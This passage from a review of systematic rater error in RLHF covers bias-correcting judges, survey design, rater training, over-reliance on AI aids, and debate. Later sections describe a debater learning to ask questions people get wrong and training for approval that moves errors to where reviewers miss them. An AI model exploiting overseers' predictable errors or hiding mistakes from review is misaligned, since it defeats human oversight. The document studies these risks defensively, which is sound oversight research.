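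The gains depended on the judge's accuracy. On all 21 kinds of bias where its accuracy exceeded 85%, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points. On the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the share rose by at most 1 point. Weak judging didn't make the results worse, which Horter and colleagues find encouraging, but the fixed-β policy already gave only 1.8% sound answers, so the results could hardly have got worse. If the judge mixes up the labels in the example above, the biased answer's lead grows from 1.1 points to about 4.9.

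### Deciding which judgments are mistakes

The human labels may have contributed very little to Horter and colleagues' result. The training data contained labels in both directions for every question, and the judge model determined which of them counted, in effect replacing the raters' judgment with its own. The judge picked out the biased answer in 82% of pairs, so a developer could have used its verdicts directly, without the raters. The policy's 67.6% is lower, but the two figures come from different questions and measure different things.

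This is fine if the judge spots the mistake better than the raters do. Horter and colleagues argue that a language model can recognize a bias more easily than avoid it, because its training text contains many discussions of biases. Their results offer some support. The judge, like the policy, was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and it recognized biased answers far more often than the untrained policy avoided them. But part of its accuracy came from the labeled examples. A judge that learned from human text may also share the misconceptions that mislead raters, and it would then favor the wrong labels and suppress the correct ones.

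Knowing more about the rater's situation could help correct the labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback using what the rater believed the AI system had done. For example, if a rater approves a broken program because they think it works, their approval shows that they value working programs. The paper analyzes when the rater's values remain ambiguous even with a model of these beliefs. It also suggests using the internal representations of large pretrained models, so that developers don't have to specify the beliefs exactly. The correction then depends on how well those representations capture what raters believe, which might improve with more capable models.

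Even an accurate model of the rater doesn't determine which choices are mistakes. Suppose a rater chooses a warm, simple answer over a more complete one. The judge may call this a bias and set β close to zero, even though the rater prefers warmth. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and say that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. That limit is reasonable for errors in judging probability, as in the Linda problem, but it offers little guidance on tone, politics or personal advice. Shapira and colleagues' penalty for agreement has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which of a user's beliefs are false.

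A small set of trusted labels offers a partial way out. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use human labels to correct a cheap but biased AI labeler. They have the AI label the same items as the humans, measure how the two differ, and adjust the training signal from a much larger set that only the AI has labeled. Removing all of the estimated bias adds noise when there are few human labels, and no number of extra AI labels can get rid of that noise. So they remove only part of it. With a very large set of AI labels, the best share to remove at each training step is:

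a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the AI labeler's bias, S is the variance left in the human signal after predicting it from the AI labels, and n is the number of human labels. If S is 100 times B², the method should remove 9% of the bias with 10 human labels, 50% with 100 and 90% with 900.

Frankel and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, so their method would reproduce any bias in those labels. But the same calculation should work if ordinary raters replace the biased labeler and carefully checked answers replace the human labels. The method would then need no theory of why the raters err. It does assume that the checked items are a random sample of all the items, which isn't true if the developer can check only the easy questions.

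## How should feedback be collected if its errors can be learned?

Correcting labels after they are collected often requires information that nobody recorded, such as who gave each label, what the rater saw first or which answers were right. Developers can record most of this with little extra effort while they collect the feedback. A good design can also turn structured error into random error, which averages out.

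### What survey researchers would change

*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly a survey because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgments. It finds that current practice falls short of survey standards, especially in construct validity (whether a question measures the intended quality), in defining which population the raters represent, and in how developers combine and interpret the answers. Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which can't show everything the company does privately. Outsiders have little other evidence to use, and Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data.

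Randomizing the order of responses takes almost no effort. Suppose raters pick the second of two equally good responses 55% of the time. If a stronger model's response always comes second, a reward model fitted with β = 1 gives that model's style about 0.2 undeserved points. Random placement cancels this effect. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) also recommends giving each rater the items in a different random order, because the previous item can influence a judgment and quality can fall during a session. Raters still get tired, but the same items aren't affected every time.

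Developers should randomly assign people to different versions of the feedback form, because a single version can't show how its wording and question order affect the answers. In *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, Eckman, Kern and colleagues describe an experiment in which about 900 people labeled 3,000 tweets using five versions of a form. The share of labels marking offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% across versions, and the share marking hate speech from 27% to 34%. Models trained on the different versions varied less, with balanced accuracy (which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label) of 77% to 80% for offensive language and 68% to 70% for hate speech. Detecting a shift of 7 percentage points between two versions takes roughly 800 independent labels per version, which would cost about $800 in total at 50 cents per label.

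Repeating items reveals slips, and repeating the share that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adds little to the cost of labeling. Rewording items reveals preferences that depend on the wording, but someone has to write the pairs and decide whether both versions mean the same thing.

A variant of this keeps the content of a response and changes only its tone, so that one version sounds more confident. If 200 raters each judge one such pair and 73% choose the confident version, the developer can estimate the tone weight at 1, give or take 0.3. The developer could then subtract that weight from the reward, if tone sways raters about as much on other pairs.

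A "no preference" option helps with raters who have no opinion but answer anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 raters have a real preference and split evenly between two responses, while the other 60 have none. If the form forces a choice and three quarters of the 60 pick the confident response, that response wins 65 to 35 and scores about 0.6 points higher. If the 60 decline to choose, the two responses score the same. But declining is also the quickest way to finish an item, so raters paid per item may overuse it. The option also doesn't help with raters who prefer a response because of its tone.

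Developers who record rater identity can measure how strict and consistent each rater is, and can notice when a pattern comes from one person who gave many ratings. The main risks are to privacy and data security. A reward model should use identity only to separate a rater's habits from the score shared across raters.

Having one person write the prompt and another rate the responses keeps the prompt from revealing the rater's habits. It should also reduce sycophancy if Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about shared misconceptions is right. But the rater then knows less about what the writer wanted.

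The time a rater spends on each task is easy to record, and a very short time on a long response suggests skimming. But time is a weak signal by itself, as the study of Setswana tweets showed, and raters who know about the timer can leave the page open.

Testing a reward model on new raters shows whether it has learned general judgments or particular people's habits. But new raters from the same pool share the pool's misconceptions. Suppose everyone in the pool picks the wrong answer on the same 10% of items. Scored against their labels, a reward model that copies them gets 100%, and one that is always right gets 90%. To rank these models correctly, the test raters need something the training raters lacked, such as expertise, time or access to sources. Such labels are expensive, but a test needs far fewer of them than training does.

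Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter also recommend testing the instructions on a few people first, and letting raters start only after they pass a set of items with known answers. These steps catch misunderstandings, but the screening also selects people who already agree with whoever wrote the answers, which is a problem if the raters are supposed to represent the public.

### Training people to fit the learner's model

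Developers usually try to build a better model of how raters choose, but they can also try to get raters to choose more as the model predicts. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move and gains 1 per coin and 50 for reaching its goal. People compared pairs of short paths, and an algorithm inferred the point values from their choices.

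People can sensibly compare the paths in more than one way. The most common model, partial return, assumes they add up the points earned along each path. The regret model assumes they judge how far each path falls short of the best possible play.

Suppose path A goes three steps toward the goal and earns −3 points, while path B goes three steps away, picks up a coin and earns −2. Partial return favors B by 1 point. Regret favors A by 5 points, because path B leaves the vehicle six steps farther from the goal than path A does, and the coin makes up for only one of those steps. If people judge by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will treat their choice of A as evidence that coins are bad.

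The researchers tried three approaches: showing people each path's score under one of the models, training them to calculate that score, and changing only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgments based on partial return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage judgments based on regret.

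| Change | Target model | People (with change / control) | Choices fit the target model better | Algorithm learned better rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
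| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not clearly | Yes |

The last column is a rough judgment from performance curves, and most of the groups were tiny. Displaying scores is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the rewards in advance. Training people in regret didn't carry over to a different game, which the researchers attribute to fatigue from learning a demanding calculation and then a second set of rules. Two new questions were tried in a version of the game with an element of chance. Neither clearly moved choices toward its own target, and one moved them toward the other's target.

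Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. In the game, they had told everyone what coins and moves were worth, so they could check whether measurement improved. Feedback on language models usually has no such known values to check against. Asking raters which answer shows better reasoning, instead of which one they prefer, might make them pay less attention to tone, but it might also replace their standard with the developer's.

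Higher agreement between raters after training wouldn't show whether the training corrected a mistake or taught everyone the same taste. If 60% of raters prefer the longer of two answers, two raters chosen at random agree 52% of the time. If training raises the share to 80%, they agree 68% of the time in either case. Raters who take the same training can also learn the same error from it.

Whether it is a problem for training to shape raters' answers depends on the raters' role. When raters apply the designers' standards, training is meant to shape their answers. When they report facts, training helps if it brings their answers closer to a trusted answer key. When they represent the public, training them toward particular answers makes them less representative. Coyne recommends splitting a rating into separate dimensions and designing the collection for each one. For example, trained people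 with access to sources could judge accuracy, while a representative sample with minimal instructions judges tone.

### Help that makes raters defer

Raters may need an AI system's help to judge difficult answers, but they can come to rely on it too much. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested two simple aids on people who knew that a model was usually right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Few participants could have answered them reliably without help.

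In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They got 73% right and the others got 69%, so neither group did better than the model. The arguments had no statistically clear effect on overall improvement.

An extended version of the paper (2025) reports that people who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate when the model was wrong, and that they generally moved less toward its answer. This analysis was exploratory, and each person saw only one question that the model got wrong. The confidence stated by those who read both sides was also less well calibrated, probably because deferring to a model that is right 75% of the time is fairly safe. For training, though, accuracy when the model is wrong matters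 most, because a label that repeats a wrong answer can't correct it.

People reached the right answer in 72 conversations even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer later in the conversation. In 40, people found contradictions in what it wrote or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways. A model that is consistently wrong would give them fewer clues to the right answer.

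The main experiment allowed much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The freelancers with research questions got 73% right, and the others got 74%. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the research questions would point a nonexpert in a useful direction.

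Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, which can justify a small increase. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding none should then raise confidence from 75% to 80%, while finding one should lower it to 33%. Averaged over all wrong answers, confidence should fall from 1.1 to 0.8 in log-odds. The participants' confidence rose instead, which suggests confirmation bias. But only 12 questions had wrong answers, and the available sources may have been misleading on some of them.

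These results come from tests of two simple aids with nonexpert judges and old models, so they are weak evidence about more elaborate methods. They do cast doubt on the success reported in a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, where people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. People may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't, which helps only as long as they know things the model doesn't.

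Showing raters evidence without a verdict seems to work better than showing them both. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people and an AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of unaided people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%.

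| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI fact-checker alone | 87.7% |
| People for the 280 uncertain sentences, fact-checker for the rest | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations for the people | 91.3% |

When raters also saw the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the fact-checker too much. The evidence helped them less as they gained practice, and the aids that pushed them toward a verdict then made them less accurate. So developers would have to keep testing whether an aid still helps.

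*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) similarly found that AI explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers and were associated with worse detection of its errors. Retrieved passages lowered reliance, with some tendency to lower it too far. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter warn that raters may defer in the same way when developers fill in a suggested label and ask them to confirm it.

### When the system chooses the questions

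A low error rate on ordinary questions can mislead if an AI system influences which questions people judge. This can happen in debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue about a claim and people answer the smaller questions that decide the argument.

Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and that asking one of these earns a debater 1 extra point. Under the standard objective, training multiplies the odds of asking such a question by e^λ:

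| Optimization pressure | Share of the debater's questions that people get wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| λ = 2 | 7% |
| λ = 5 | 60% |
| λ = 10 | Over 99% |

People are as reliable as before on any given question, but the debater now asks different questions. This works only if the debater can predict which questions people get wrong. If the errors were random, people would still get 1% of the questions wrong, however much the debater trained.

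*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a version of debate for people who are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues for a claim, and the other, Bob, argues against it. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the person's answers to them with any answers he likes.

When both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument survives every set Bob could choose. One of those sets contains exactly the questions people get wrong, so she can't rely on their mistakes to win with a false claim.

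Bob couldn't write out such a large set in practice. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a sample of questions would show whether he overrules people too often. But Cliff would need to work out a great deal in advance, and the method's guarantees are less clear when the debaters have limited computing power.

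The guarantee also depends on what "all questions" means. If it means the questions people normally face, trained debaters may ask questions so strange that Bob's set covers all of them. Alice could then prove nothing, even when she is right. If it means the questions that come up in debates, the method is safe only if people rarely get those wrong, which a low error rate on normal questions doesn't show.

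In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide more accurate answers. He said developers could also raise ε until the method stops making progress and then lower it a little. He wasn't enthusiastic about this option, which sets ε by what keeps the method useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

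Comparing people's answers with experts' answers will underestimate ε if the experts make some of the same errors. The comparison also requires many answers when ε is small. To be 95% confident that people are wrong less than 1% of the time, a developer needs to check about 300 answers and find no errors. For an error rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 answers with no errors.

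Wei Dai also doubted that many claims have arguments this robust. With a million equally common questions and ε = 1%, Bob can replace any 10,000 answers. A narrow claim, such as one about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, may depend on far fewer answers. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a fuller theory of human error, because some causes, such as manipulation, produce predictable mistakes. Such a theory could complement Irving's method, which is meant for errors in unknown places.

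Training can change which mistakes people have to catch, even when the questions stay the same. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training for human approval concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to notice them. They discuss AI agents that do safety research, but the argument applies to any output that people approve or reject.

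Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 10 contain an obvious mistake and 10 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 9 of the obvious mistakes and 2 of the subtle ones, or 55% overall. Of the 9 mistakes they miss, 8 are subtle. If training makes the system's outputs resemble the approved ones, it will make about half as many mistakes as before, but reviewers will catch only 28% of them. A catch rate measured before training would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes afterward.

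Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong programs after the model was trained, which gives this argument some support. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure the effect, and they acknowledge that many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch. They expect better judges and interfaces to help but not to be enough on the hardest tasks. Breaking those tasks into smaller ones may help too, but some of these will still require difficult judgments.

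Developers should measure how often raters catch mistakes in the current policy's outputs, and repeat the measurement as training continues. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research on tasks that experts can check easily but nonexperts can't, so that researchers can use the experts' answers to find what the nonexperts missed. They also suggest having an AI agent hide errors for reviewers to find, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones training produces.

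The table matches the main types of error to these measures and rates the evidence for each.

| Type of error | Measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favoring the first or second response | Random placement | Strong, because the bias cancels by design |
| Influence of question order and wording | Several versions of the form | Good for detecting shifts in labels, limited for improving models |
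| Slips | Repeated items | Good for measuring slips across a dataset, weak for ranking individual raters |
| Answers from people with no opinion | "No preference" option | Plausible, with little direct evidence from preference data |
| Rater-specific habits | Recorded identity and new test raters | Good for written examples and scores, weaker for choices between responses |
| Skimming and fatigue | Time on task | Weak |
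| Choices that don't fit the learner's model | Training or a different question | Limited to small experiments with simple games |
| Deference to an AI system | Evidence without a verdict | Good for fact-checking, but the benefit fades with practice |
| Deference to an AI system | Arguments for both answers | One exploratory result |
| Misconceptions that raters share | Test raters with expertise or sources | Sound in principle, but limited to questions that someone can check |
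| Bias toward a known feature, such as tone | Pairs that differ only in that feature | Good for detecting the bias, largely untested for removing it |
| Errors that a system seeks out | Debate that tolerates a fraction ε of errors | Theory only |
| Errors that survive training for approval | Repeated tests on current outputs | Supported by argument and indirect evidence |
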